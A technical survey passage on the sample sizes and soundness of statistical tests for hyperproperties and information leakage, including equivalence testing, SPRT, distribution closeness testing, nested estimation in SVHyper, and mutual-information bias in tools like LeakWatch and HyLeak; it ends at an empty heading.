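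With a very large sample, a test of exact equality rejects systems over differences too small to matter. Exact equality rarely holds in practice, because models are never quite right and measurements are imprecise. Statisticians are outspoken about the pitfalls of exact null hypotheses, according to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021).

### Equivalence testing

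In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is that the two probabilities differ by at least τ, rather than that they are equal, so the tester needs evidence to conclude that they are close. A common method uses two one-sided tests, one of the claim that the first probability exceeds the second by τ or more, and one of the reverse. If both tests reject at the 5 per cent level, the tester concludes that the probabilities are equal up to τ. The chance of wrongly concluding this is still at most 5 per cent, because at most one of the two claims can be true. In practice, the tester computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the first probability minus the second and checks that it lies entirely between −τ and τ.

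Two probabilities can pass an equivalence test even when the interval for the gap between them excludes 0. If a million runs for each condition give frequencies of 0.500 and 0.503, the interval for the gap is 0.0018 to 0.0042. An ordinary test finds a difference, while an equivalence test with τ = 0.01 finds equality up to τ. Both results are correct, because the gap is nonzero but smaller than τ. With few runs, the interval is wide and extends beyond τ, so a tester who collects too little data can't certify equality.

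For two probabilities near 1/2 and a tolerance of τ = 0.05, an equivalence test needs about 2,600 runs for each probability to pass a truly equal pair 95 per cent of the time. An ordinary test needs the same number to detect a gap of 0.05 equally reliably. Showing equality takes many runs because τ is usually small, and because the probabilities in a real system may differ slightly, which leaves a smaller margin below τ. If the true gap is 0.04, the test must distinguish 0.04 from 0.05, which takes about 54,000 runs for each probability.

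### Fixed sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality

The figures above rely on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds for every sample size and every true probability. Let X₁, …, X_N be independent results between 0 and 1 with average p. For any s > 0,

Pr(observed mean − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · (E[e^(s(X − p))])^N ≤ e^(−sNε + Ns²/8).

The first step is Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The second uses a lemma of Hoeffding's for quantities that vary within an interval of length 1. The choice s = 4ε makes the bound smallest and turns it into e^(−2Nε²). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

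N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.0002, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate one probability. Halving ε quadruples N, but reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it.

To estimate a gap to within 0.01, one can estimate each probability to within 0.005 and allow each estimate a failure probability of 0.025. The formula then gives ln(80)/0.00005, or about 87,600 runs for each. This split is wasteful. It guards against both estimates being off by the full 0.005 in opposite directions, which is much less likely than either error alone. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the difference between the two means, where it gives N = ln(2/δ)/ε². These are the costs of estimating a gap to within 0.01 with δ = 0.05:

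| Method | Runs for each probability | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, error and risk split in two | 87,641 | 175,282 |
| The same, with half the risk held in reserve | 101,504 | 203,008 |
| Hoeffding, applied to the difference | 36,889 | 73,778 |
| Normal approximation, probabilities near 1/2 | about 19,200 | about 38,400 |

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) uses the rule in the second row for its tool, SVHyper. The paper's logic assigns numbers to formulas instead of truth values, so SVHyper estimates the gap itself. The tool reserves half of the risk for errors in nested subformulas, even when a formula has no nested subformulas. This is why the paper reports 203,008 runs for comparisons at ε = 0.01 and 8,122 at ε = 0.05.

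Ahmadian and Torfah applied the tool to GabFeed, the chat server whose response time depends on its secret key. For two keys, they estimated that the probabilities of finishing within 50, 100 and 150 steps differ by 0.173, 0.248 and 0.011. They count a difference above ε = 0.01 as a violation. With an error of up to 0.01, the first two estimates still show a violation, but the third is compatible with any true difference from 0.001 to 0.021, so it doesn't show one.

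The problem comes from using the same number for the requirement's tolerance and the estimate's error. A sound rule with separate values for the tolerance τ and the error ε accepts when the estimated gap is at most τ − ε, rejects when it is above τ + ε, and otherwise requires more runs. For τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference gives about 148,000 runs for each probability.

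### How long a sequential test runs

Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred samples for GabFeed because their SPRT stops early when the case is easy. Wald's theory gives a way to calculate how many samples this saves.

Each sample moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio one step up or down. If the threshold is p, the true probability is q and ε is small, the average step is approximately

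2ε(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

By an identity of Wald's, the average number of steps times the average size of a step equals the average final value. For error limits α = β, a test whose verdict is almost certain ends near ln(1/α) in one direction or the other. Writing d for the distance |q − p|, we get

average number of samples ≈ p(1 − p) · ln(1/α) / (2εd).

At the edge of the indifference region, d equals ε, so the number grows as 1/ε². Far from the edge, d hardly depends on ε, and the number grows only as 1/ε. (At the threshold itself the average step is 0. The logarithm then wanders until it happens to reach a limit, which takes about p(1 − p) · ln²(1/α) / (4ε²) samples.)

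Because of this slower growth, Wang and colleagues usually needed only about ten times as many samples to make the half-width ten times smaller. GabFeed and the noninterference program had large leaks, so d was large.

A system that satisfies the requirement cannot be far from the edge in this sense. If two probabilities are equal, the distance from their gap to the threshold τ is exactly τ, and ε has to be smaller than that. The formula carries over to a gap if one replaces p(1 − p) with the sum of the two variances, which is at most 0.5. The following averages are for the claim that the first probability exceeds the second by less than τ, with α = β = 0.01 and ε = τ/2:

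| True gap | Runs for each probability, τ = 0.01 | Runs for each probability, τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 5,700 | 47,000 |
| 0 | 23,000 | 2,300,000 |

A tenfold smaller tolerance makes a large violation about ten times as expensive to find and equality a hundred times as expensive to confirm.

Even with an average of 23,000 runs, the SPRT guarantees slightly less than an equivalence test does. Its indifference region extends from 0.005 to 0.015, so it limits false acceptances only for gaps of at least 0.015. A user who wants that limit to hold for every gap above 0.01 has to move the region to between 0 and 0.01. Equal probabilities, which have a gap of 0, then lie on the region's edge, and the average number of runs doubles to about 45,000.

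### Events that almost never happen

Many requirements concern probabilities close to 0 or 1, such as "two runs give different outputs with probability below 0.001". These are much cheaper to confirm. If the failure rate is θ or more, N independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − θ)^N. A tester who sees no failure can therefore claim a rate below θ, with failure probability δ, after

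N = ln δ / ln(1 − θ)

runs. For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,995. A convenient approximation is that N runs without a failure support a rate below 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the rate to within 0.001 with Hoeffding's inequality would take 1.8 million runs, because the inequality allows for the variance of a fair coin, while the results of a system that hardly ever fails barely vary.

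Ahmadian and Torfah derive the same rule from the SPRT by setting one hypothesis to a failure rate of 0. A single failure then rules out that hypothesis and ends the test, while each success moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by ln(1 − θ) until it reaches ln δ. The test can miss failures rarer than θ. In one of their circuit experiments, they tested whether the address to which a bus master sends data affects the data line. After 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 0.05, their tool reported no effect, although the exact checker MCHyper had already found one.

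If the system fails occasionally, the tester needs a larger sample. One failure in about 4,740 runs, or two in about 6,300, also supports a rate below 0.001. But the tester has to choose the sample size before seeing the results. Suppose the plan is to stop after 2,995 runs if there are no failures, and to continue to 4,742 if there is exactly one. A system with a failure rate of 0.001 then has two chances to pass, which raises the probability that it passes from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

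The rule extends to comparisons. If an outcome never appears in 2,995 runs under each of two secrets, its two probabilities differ by less than 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. The 5 per cent risk of error doesn't need to be split between the two samples, because a gap of 0.001 or more requires the outcome to have a probability of at least 0.001 under one of the secrets, and that secret's sample would miss it at most 5 per cent of the time. For the race with h = 5 and h = 6, where l = 1 has probabilities 1/4096 and 1/16384, l = 1 is absent from both samples only about 40 per cent of the time.

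For rare outcomes, an absolute tolerance can also be the wrong requirement. Suppose a message appears with probability 0.0009 under one secret and never under the other. The gap is within τ = 0.001, yet an observer who sees the message knows the secret. Differential privacy excludes this case because it limits the ratio of the probabilities.

### Distributions over many outcomes

So far each run has had two possible results. If a run can end in any of k outcomes, noninterference requires two distributions to agree. The usual measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. Testing each outcome with tolerance τ therefore guarantees only a total variation distance of at most kτ/2. To guarantee a distance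 of at most 0.1, τ can be as large as 0.02 with ten outcomes, but only 0.0000002 with a million.

Testing the distributions as wholes is far more efficient. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, draw about m samples from each and count how often every outcome i appears, Xᵢ times in one sample and Yᵢ times in the other. They then compute

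Z = Σᵢ ((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ),

leaving out the outcomes that never appear, and report "equal" if Z is at most a constant times √m. If the distributions are equal, each appearance of an outcome is as likely to be in one sample as in the other, like heads and tails of a fair coin. The squared difference between heads and tails in j flips averages j, so after the subtraction every term averages 0. An outcome that appears only once contributes exactly 0, which means that all the evidence comes from repetitions.

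Let Δ be the sum of the gaps, or twice the total variation distance. To tell equal distributions from distributions at least Δ apart, the number of samples has to grow as

max{ k^(2/3) / Δ^(4/3), k^(1/2) / Δ² }.

Chan and colleagues prove that their test achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For a total variation distance of 0.1, Δ is 0.2, and the formula gives 79 for k = 10 and about 85,500 for k = 1,000,000. Learning each distribution to the same accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to k/Δ², which is 250 for k = 10 and 25 million for k = 1,000,000. All these figures omit constant factors, so they show how the number of samples grows but not exactly how many are needed. They also assume a success probability of only 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict reduces the probability of error exponentially, and by Hoeffding's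 inequality 83 repetitions bring it below 1 per cent.

The power 2/3 arises because matches among common outcomes can mask differences among rare ones. Suppose that 10,000 common outcomes share half the probability equally in both distributions. Each distribution spreads the other half evenly over 250,000 rare outcomes, and the two have no rare outcome in common, so the total variation distance is 1/2. With 5,000 samples from each, the common outcomes produce about 625 matches between the samples, give or take 30. If the distributions were equal, the rare outcomes would add about 25 more matches, too few to distinguish from that variation. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) gives a theorem, credited there to Valiant, that applies to every algorithm. If the number of samples grows more slowly than k^(2/3), then for large enough k there are distributions this far apart that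 the algorithm cannot tell from equal ones.

### The price of tolerance

Chan and colleagues' guarantee covers only distributions that are exactly equal or at least Δ apart. If the distributions differ slightly, the test may report either result. A tester who wants harmless differences to pass has to set a second distance, Δ₀, up to which the test should accept. Canonne and colleagues show that this adds a term of at most

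k · max{ Δ₀/Δ², (Δ₀/Δ²)² }

to the rate above, up to a constant factor. They also prove that any test needs at least this much divided by log k. The cost depends on Δ₀/Δ² and not, as one might expect, on the ratio Δ₀/Δ.

For a total variation distance of 0.1, again without constant factors, the upper bounds are:

| Total variation distance to tolerate | k = 10 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 85,500 |
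| 0.001 | 80 | 135,500 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 585,500 |
| 0.05 | 142 | 6,300,000 |

With ten outcomes, tolerance requires few extra samples. With a million, tolerating half the distance that the test must detect requires about 74 times as many samples. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of up to 14, but it still implies a large increase in samples. Canonne and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need Δ₀ as an input. For a given Δ and number of samples, it tolerates nearly as large a difference as any test could.

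Measuring distance differently can avoid the need for so many samples. Chan and colleagues also give a test for the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. It distinguishes distances up to ε from distances of 2ε or more, and needs at most a constant factor more samples than a test of exact equality. But the ℓ₂ distance can be small even between very different distributions if the differences are spread over many outcomes. For example, two distributions that are each uniform over a different half of a million outcomes never produce the same result, yet their ℓ₂ distance is only 0.002. Grouping the outcomes into a few categories before testing also reduces the number of samples needed, but the test then misses any difference within a category.

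## What do nested and worst-case requirements cost?

Every password checker leaks a little information, because a failed login rules out one password. A useful requirement therefore limits the probability that an attacker's best guess succeeds. This probability is the maximum, over all guesses, of the probability over users that a guess is right, so a statistical model checker has to estimate a separate probability for each guess it tries. Such nesting can multiply the number of runs by thousands, and no number of runs gives a guarantee about a maximum without further assumptions.

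### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

Ahmadian and Torfah designed Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL) for such requirements. The value of a formula is a number:

```
Φ ::= c | f(π₁,…,πₖ) | E π~ψ. Φ | MAX π~ψ. Φ | MIN π~ψ. Φ | abs(Φ) | Φ + Φ | Φ − Φ
```

Here c is a constant, and f computes a number from whole traces, such as the difference between two running times. E π. Φ is the average of Φ over a random trace π, while MAX and MIN give its largest and smallest values over all traces that can occur. If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the event's probability. The password requirement is

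MAX π₁. E π₂. match(π₁, π₂) ≤ λ,

where π₁ supplies the guess, π₂ supplies the user's password, and "match" is 1 if they are the same.

The optional ψ restricts a trace by its relation to earlier ones. For example, it can limit an average to traces with the same input as π₁. Unlike the implications in the HyperPCTL* formulas, this is true conditioning, so it doesn't shrink the gap between two conditional probabilities.

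The relation still has to fix the right inputs. Ahmadian and Torfah's general formula for probabilistic noninterference takes two traces with the same public input and computes, for each, the probability that a random run with that input produces the same output. Neither probability fixes the secret, so the formula compares the probabilities of two outputs rather than of one output under two secrets. A program that prints 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the secret, gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it leaks nothing. A program that prints a secret bit gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if both values of the bit are equally likely. A correct formula would fix each trace's secret and compare the two probabilities of producing a third trace's output.

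QHL doesn't allow a probability inside a temporal operator, so it can't express "with probability 0.9, the run reaches a state from which failure has probability below 0.01". Checking this would require starting new runs from the middle of an old one. Ahmadian and Torfah accept this limit so that SVHyper works on systems whose internal state is hidden. QHL also lacks products and ratios. It has no comparisons inside formulas, so it can't express the share of guesses that succeed with probability above 0.01.

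### The recursive algorithm

SVHyper evaluates a formula from the outermost quantifier inwards:

1. It divides the tolerance ε equally among the quantifiers.
2. At each quantifier, it holds half of the available failure probability in reserve for errors in the inner values.
3. It draws traces for the quantifier and calls itself on the inner formula for each one. An expectation needs a number N of traces that Hoeffding's inequality fixes in advance, so each call gets 1/N of the reserve. For a maximum or minimum, the tool draws batches until the estimate is precise enough. The m-th batch gets a share proportional to 1/m², because such shares have a finite sum.
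4. It combines the inner values into an average, maximum or minimum.

SVHyper draws a trace that satisfies a relation by running the system repeatedly and discarding traces that don't satisfy it. If a random run satisfies the relation with probability c, each accepted trace takes 1/c runs on average. Matching a random 16-bit input therefore takes an average of 65,536 runs. A relation that concerns only the start of a run takes less computation, because the tool can abandon a run at the first mismatch or restart the system from a saved state. If the relation has probability 0, as when two real-valued measurements have to be identical, this method never produces an accepted trace.

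The largest value in a sample may be lower than the true maximum, so SVHyper extrapolates with extreme value theory. It keeps the values above a high threshold u, for example the top 5 per cent, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ to the amounts by which they exceed u. If ξ is negative, the modelled values have an upper limit of u − σ/ξ, which the tool uses as its estimate of the maximum. For u = 10, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.5, the estimate is 12. If ξ is 0 or more, the estimate is infinite. The tool stops when an approximate confidence interval for the limit is narrow enough. It estimates minima in the same way from the lowest values.

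### When one level is enough

Suppose we want to estimate two nested expectations, E π₁. E π₂. f, where f is between 0 and 1, with a total tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a total failure probability of δ = 0.05. Each quantifier gets a tolerance of 0.05. The outer quantifier uses half of the failure probability, 0.025, for its own sampling and needs 877 runs. Each of these runs requires an inner call, and the 877 calls share the other 0.025. Each call also uses only half of its share for sampling, about 0.000014, so it needs 2,371 runs. The total is 877 × 2,371, or about 2.1 million runs.

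An average of averages is an average over pairs, so a tester can draw a new π₁ and a new π₂ each time, and 185 pairs are enough. At ε = 0.01, the recursion needs about 29 billion runs, while sampling pairs directly takes 18,445 pairs.

This flattening is valid if the operation between the two averages is linear, such as a sum or multiplication by a constant (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017, *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*). The choice of π₂ may depend on π₁.

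A threshold or a maximum between the levels is nonlinear. Suppose that in one system every π₁ matches a random π₂ with probability 0.5, while in another, half of the π₁ match with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The maximum is 0.5 in the first system and 0.9 in the second. The share of π₁ with a matching probability above 0.6 is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. But a freshly drawn pair matches with probability 0.5 in both, so counting matches among such pairs can't distinguish the systems, no matter how many pairs are drawn. The tester has to try several π₂ with the same π₁.

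The extra computation needed depends on the operation. The first three rows below follow from Rainforth and colleagues' results, and the last comes from *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018). The rates are upper bounds, and ε is the typical error of the estimate.

| Between the two averages | Runs grow as | Factor for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear operation | 1/ε² | 100 |
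| Smooth function | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |
| Function with kinks, such as an absolute value | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 |
| Threshold, with adaptive inner samples | 1/ε^2.5 | about 320 |

The adaptive method uses few inner runs on a π₁ whose inner average is clearly above or below the threshold. Its rate depends on the assumption that these averages don't cluster at the threshold.

Two nested minima are also a single minimum over pairs. This applies to the circuit experiment in which SVHyper missed a violation. Testing 59 new pairs without a failure would have shown, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent of pairs fail. The tool's budget rule implies that it spread its 90,000 samples over only 200 outer traces. Testing 90,000 independent pairs without a failure would have shown, at the same confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 30,000 pairs fail.

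### Passwords, power and anonymity

Ahmadian and Torfah tested SVHyper on three simulated systems with δ = 0.05. These are selected results:

| Quantity | System size | ε | Samples | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of best password guess | 10⁴ passwords | 0.02 | 17.1 million | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| | 10¹² passwords | 0.02 | 37.1 million | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Power leakage (millivolts) | 4-bit register | 4 | 640,480 | 7.22 | 7.0 |
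| | 8-bit register | 4 | 1.5 million | 11.35 | 12.0 |
| | 16-bit register | 4 | 341 million | 21.23 | 22.0 |
| Smallest anonymity set (users) | batches of 6 | 2 | 134,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | batches of 15 | 1.5 | 20.9 million | 3.97 | 4.0 |

Every estimate was within its tolerance, and the slowest took 23 minutes.

For the password system, the budget rule reproduces the published sample counts exactly if SVHyper tried only 300 guesses for the smallest dictionary and 600 for the largest. Almost all the runs are used to estimate each guess's chance of success, which takes 50,000 to 69,000 runs per guess. A few passwords are very common and most are rare, so 300 to 600 guesses are enough if the tool draws them from the same distribution as the passwords. A password with probability 0.05, for example, is then almost certain to appear among 600 guesses. But the tool could easily miss an effective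 guess that it rarely draws.

This particular maximum doesn't need nesting, because the tester can use one sample of passwords for every guess and take the frequency of the most common password. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the errors of all cumulative frequencies at once, so 18,445 passwords are enough for the same ε and δ.

The power experiment simulates a chip whose power use depends on how many bits flip in a register, plus random noise meant to hide the signal. The formula maximizes, over runs, the average difference in power use between a run and others with the same input and random keys. For the 4-bit register, the tolerance of 4 millivolts is more than half the true value, and there are only 4,096 combinations of one input and two keys. Sampling is more useful for the 16-bit register, which has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. But the maximum is taken over whole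 runs, so it reflects the worst noise as well as the worst input. With unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, the true maximum would be infinite.

The anonymity experiment concerns a mixnet, a network that shuffles batches of messages to hide who sent which. SVHyper took 20.9 million samples to estimate the smallest number of different senders in a batch of 15 messages. Simple division gives the same answer, because if each user may send at most four messages, the batch has at least 15/4 senders, which rounds up to four.

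### Is the guarantee for maxima sound?

Ahmadian and Torfah's soundness theorem states that the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality and the division of δ justify this for formulas with only expectations. No sampling method can guarantee the same accuracy for maxima in every system, because any fixed number of runs will almost certainly miss a sufficiently rare leaking input. Extreme value theory avoids this problem by assuming that the unseen part of the tail continues the pattern of the observed part.

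Even if this assumption holds, the confidence interval is only approximate, and the approximation relies on a large sample. With a threshold at the top 5 per cent, 300 guesses leave about 15 values for estimating both σ and ξ. According to *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022), the fitted parameters are approximately normally distributed only if ξ is above −1/2. A quantity spread evenly up to its maximum has ξ = −1, so the usual standard errors don't apply to it.

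Discrete values cause a more basic problem, because the generalised Pareto distribution is continuous and doesn't allow ties, as *Discrete Extremes* (2017) points out. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) also warns that the condition behind the fit can be inadequate for discrete variables. Ahmadian and Torfah recognise this for values of 0 and 1, where they use a sequential test instead, but the success probabilities of password guesses are discrete too. In the smallest dictionary, the best guess has probability 0.185. If guesses follow the password distribution, about 55 of the 300 guesses share this maximum, and their inner estimates differ only because of estimation error. The highest of 55 such estimates would typically be almost 0.004 too high. The published estimate is 0.003 too high, and those for the four larger dictionaries are 0.001 or 0.002 too high.

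The proof also assumes that the error in the estimated maximum is no larger than the largest error in the inner values. This is true of the largest value in a sample, but not of a fitted limit. For example, with σ = 1, changing ξ from −0.1 to −0.05 moves the limit from u + 10 to u + 20. The algorithm also checks after every batch whether it can stop, and it doesn't correct for these repeated checks.

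*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast how the risk of an undesired response grows with the number of queries. This task is less demanding because it doesn't require an absolute maximum. The paper lists tests of fit and uncertainty estimates among possible improvements.

### All inputs or most inputs

A requirement on most inputs, rather than all, needs no extrapolation. If a tester draws 299 random guesses and knows how likely each is to succeed, then at 95 per cent confidence fewer than 1 per cent of all guesses are more likely to succeed than the best of the 299. This holds for discrete values too. SVHyper's test for values of 0 and 1 also covers most runs instead of all, because its ε is then the share of runs it may overlook rather than an error in the value.

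A requirement that holds for 99 per cent of inputs may be enough if failures affect users at random, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. If there are few inputs, a tester can check them all. Estimating one probability for each of ten inputs to within 0.1, with a 5 per cent risk that any estimate misses by more, takes 300 runs per input. With 1,000 inputs, it takes 530 runs per input.

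Wang and colleagues use HyperPSTL for a nested "most" requirement on a network that sends each job to the server with the shortest queue. In at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs, given the time at which server 1 overloads, server 2 should be about as likely to overload more than t before that time as more than t after it. Their algorithm applies an inner test to each outer run and counts the runs that pass. It then widens this count into an interval to allow for wrong inner results, and reaches a decision only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. The published formula for the interval swaps "minimum" and "maximum", so the interval always includes everything from 0 to the number of runs and the algorithm never reaches a decision.

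The experiments needed between 31 and 730 sampled runs on average, and all verdicts were correct. Many more runs can be needed if many outer runs lie near the inner threshold. Because the inner test has no indifference region, the number of runs it needs grows at least as fast as 1/d², where d is the distance to the threshold. If d has a positive density at 0, the average number of runs is infinite.

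In one of the negative verdicts, for t = 0.1, the test rejected the claim that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.5 in at least half of the runs. This means they differ by more than 0.5 in more than half of the runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that they do so in 90 per cent of runs, which is a much stronger claim.

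## How is information leakage estimated from runs?

Probabilistic noninterference either holds or fails, whereas leakage measures show how serious a failure is by quantifying how much an observer learns about a secret from an output. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) class these measures as hyperproperties in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, because they depend on the probabilities of all runs together. Estimates from samples tend to be too high, because chance differences between the runs for different secrets look like leakage.

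### Measuring the leak in the race

A channel is a table with a row for each secret x and a column for each observation y. Each entry is the probability of y given x. The race between two threads, with secrets 0 and 5, gives this channel:

| | l = 1 | l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| h = 5 | 1/4096 | 4095/4096 |

The leakage also depends on the prior, the probabilities of the secrets before anyone sees an output. Let both secrets have probability 1/2.

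Mutual information measures the average drop in uncertainty about the secret once the output is known. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information I(X;Y) is H(X) minus the average entropy of X once Y is known. Swapping X and Y gives the same number, so the leak can also be computed from the entropy of the output. The output l has entropy 0.544 bits. Given the secret, its entropy is 0.811 bits for h = 0 and 0.003 bits for h = 5, or 0.407 bits on average. The race therefore leaks 0.544 − 0.407 = 0.137 bits.

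Bayes vulnerability is the probability that an attacker's best single guess is right. Before the run it is 1/2. After the run, the attacker guesses 0 on seeing l = 1 and 5 on seeing l = 2, and is right with probability 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 4095/4096 ≈ 0.625. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the vulnerability after the run to the vulnerability before it, here log₂(0.625/0.5) ≈ 0.32 bits. With two equally likely secrets, the vulnerability after the run is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two rows.

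If the prior is unknown, one can use the capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all priors. For the race, the capacity is 0.143 bits, reached when h = 0 has probability 0.38.

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ greatly. Suppose one program reveals a random 64-bit key completely in one run out of eight and nothing otherwise, while another always reveals 8 bits of the key. The mutual information is 8 bits for both. But an attacker with one guess succeeds with probability 1/8 against the first program and 1/2⁵⁶ against the second, so the min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the first and 8 bits for the second.

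Mutual information is zero exactly when all secrets that can occur have the same row, which is the noninterference formula for a single output. Min-entropy leakage is zero under the same condition if the secrets are equally likely, but otherwise it can be zero even when there is a leak. Suppose the race has secrets 0 and 1, and h = 0 has probability 0.1. The best guess is 1 whatever l is, so the output doesn't improve the attacker's chances and the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the mutual information is 0.022 bits.

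### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The simplest estimator runs the system N times, counts how often each pair of secret and output occurs, and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Its estimates are too high on average. Suppose a system has two secrets and 50 equally likely outputs and leaks nothing. In 1,000 runs, each output appears about ten times with each secret, give or take three. The observed output frequencies for the two secrets therefore differ by chance, and the formula gives a leakage above zero.

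When nothing leaks and N is large, 2N times the estimate approximately follows a χ² distribution with (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of secrets and outputs. The average of this distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the bias is

(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N).

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.443 bits. In the example, the bias is 49/2,000 = 0.0245 nats, or 0.035 bits.

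The same formula approximates the bias when there is a real leak, so one can subtract this bias from the estimate. The test for leakage at the 5 per cent level uses the uncorrected estimate. The χ² limit for 49 degrees of freedom is 66.3, so an estimate above 66.3/2,000 nats, or 0.048 bits, is evidence of a leak. A lower estimate doesn't prove that the leakage is zero, because samples can't prove exact equality.

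The formula requires many more runs than the table has cells. If a system has so many outputs that 1,000 runs never produce the same one twice, each output in the sample occurs with only one secret. With two equally likely secrets, the plug-in estimate is then about 1 bit, a complete leak, even if the output doesn't depend on the secret at all.

### Testing a remailer

*Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* (Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha) applies this theory to capacity. Its tool estimates the channel from runs, then uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to search for the worst prior. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all secrets and repeatedly gives more weight to those whose rows differ most from the average row. The estimate converges to the true capacity as the numbers of runs and iterations increase.

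One experiment tested Mixminion, a remailer that works as a mixnet for email. The secret was the order in which three messages entered a node, and the observation was the order in which they left, with six possible orders for each. Over 1,000 runs, the capacity estimate was 0.023 bits. With 25 degrees of freedom, noise alone gives 0.018 bits on average and less than 0.027 bits 95 per cent of the time, so the estimate is not evidence of a leak. (The paper gives the limit as 0.0355 bits, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

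The χ² theorem assumes a prior fixed in advance, but the tool chooses the prior from the data, which can only raise the estimate. With equally likely orders, the published table gives only about 0.012 bits. The test may therefore give too many false alarms, but this upward bias makes the finding of no evidence of leakage more reliable.

A second experiment also recorded the number and size of packets. It had 436 different outputs and 10,000 runs, an average of fewer than four runs per cell of the table. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues report a corrected estimate of 0.0249 and call it consistent with zero. But by their formula, a corrected estimate in bits should stay below about 0.008 when nothing leaks. Many outputs were rare, which makes the χ² approximation unreliable, so we can't tell from this result whether information leaked.

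### LeakWatch and HyLeak

LeakWatch estimates information leakage from Java programs by running them repeatedly. The programmer marks the secret and observable values in the source code. In *LeakWatch*, Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic (2014) tested the tool on an implementation of the dining cryptographers with four diners, one of whom pays. The payer's identity contains 2 bits of information. After 2,600 runs, the tool estimated that the public messages leak 1.15 bits of this. After 6,080 runs, it estimated the min-entropy leakage at 0.47 bits, which raises the chance of guessing the payer from 25 to about 35 per cent.

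The order of the announcements revealed who was paying, because the payer first sent payment details to the waiter and so tended to announce a result late. The protocol itself was not at fault. When every diner waited 100 milliseconds before announcing, LeakWatch found no leak in 5,700 runs.

The tool gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval if the runs are independent and there are enough of them. To keep the runs independent, it loads a fresh copy of the program's classes for each one. It uses a rule of thumb to decide when it has enough runs: at least four per cell, no new secrets or outputs since the last check, and a corrected estimate that has stopped changing much. In a large table with four runs per cell, the bias is still about 1/8 nat, or 0.18 bits, so the interval depends heavily on the correction. The paper defines mutual information in bits but states the χ² result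 without converting units. In the example with 50 outputs, anyone who copied the formulas would subtract 0.0245 nats from 0.035 bits and report a leak of 0.011 bits that doesn't exist.

Sampling alone wastes runs on parts of a program that are easy to analyse. *HyLeak*, by Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, presents a tool that splits a program into components, analyses some exactly and samples the others. The tool combines the results into one table, estimates the mutual information, corrects for bias and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. The bias and the variance are sums over the sampled components, so the tool can allocate more runs to those that contribute most to the error.

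One of HyLeak's examples is a random walk. The secret is one of 500 starting positions, which the program rounds to one of five. The walker then takes 14 random steps of 10 metres, and the attacker sees the final position. Exact analysis would have to follow exponentially many paths, and pure sampling would have to fill 500 rows, one for each secret. HyLeak detects that the walk depends on the secret only through the rounded position, so it can sample from the five positions and use the results for all 500 secrets.

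Biondi and colleagues' formula for the bias counts only the pairs of secret and output that can occur. With D such pairs, the bias for a purely sampled program is (D − |X| − |Y| + 1)/(2N). The walk has 45 possible final positions, 15 from each start. For 100,000 runs, the bias is 0.05 bits with 500 separate rows and 0.0002 bits with five. The paper reports smaller errors for HyLeak than for pure sampling with the same number of runs. But HyLeak requires source code written in its own small language and assumes that all secrets are equally likely. Its interval also relies on large samples.

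### Classifiers for large output spaces

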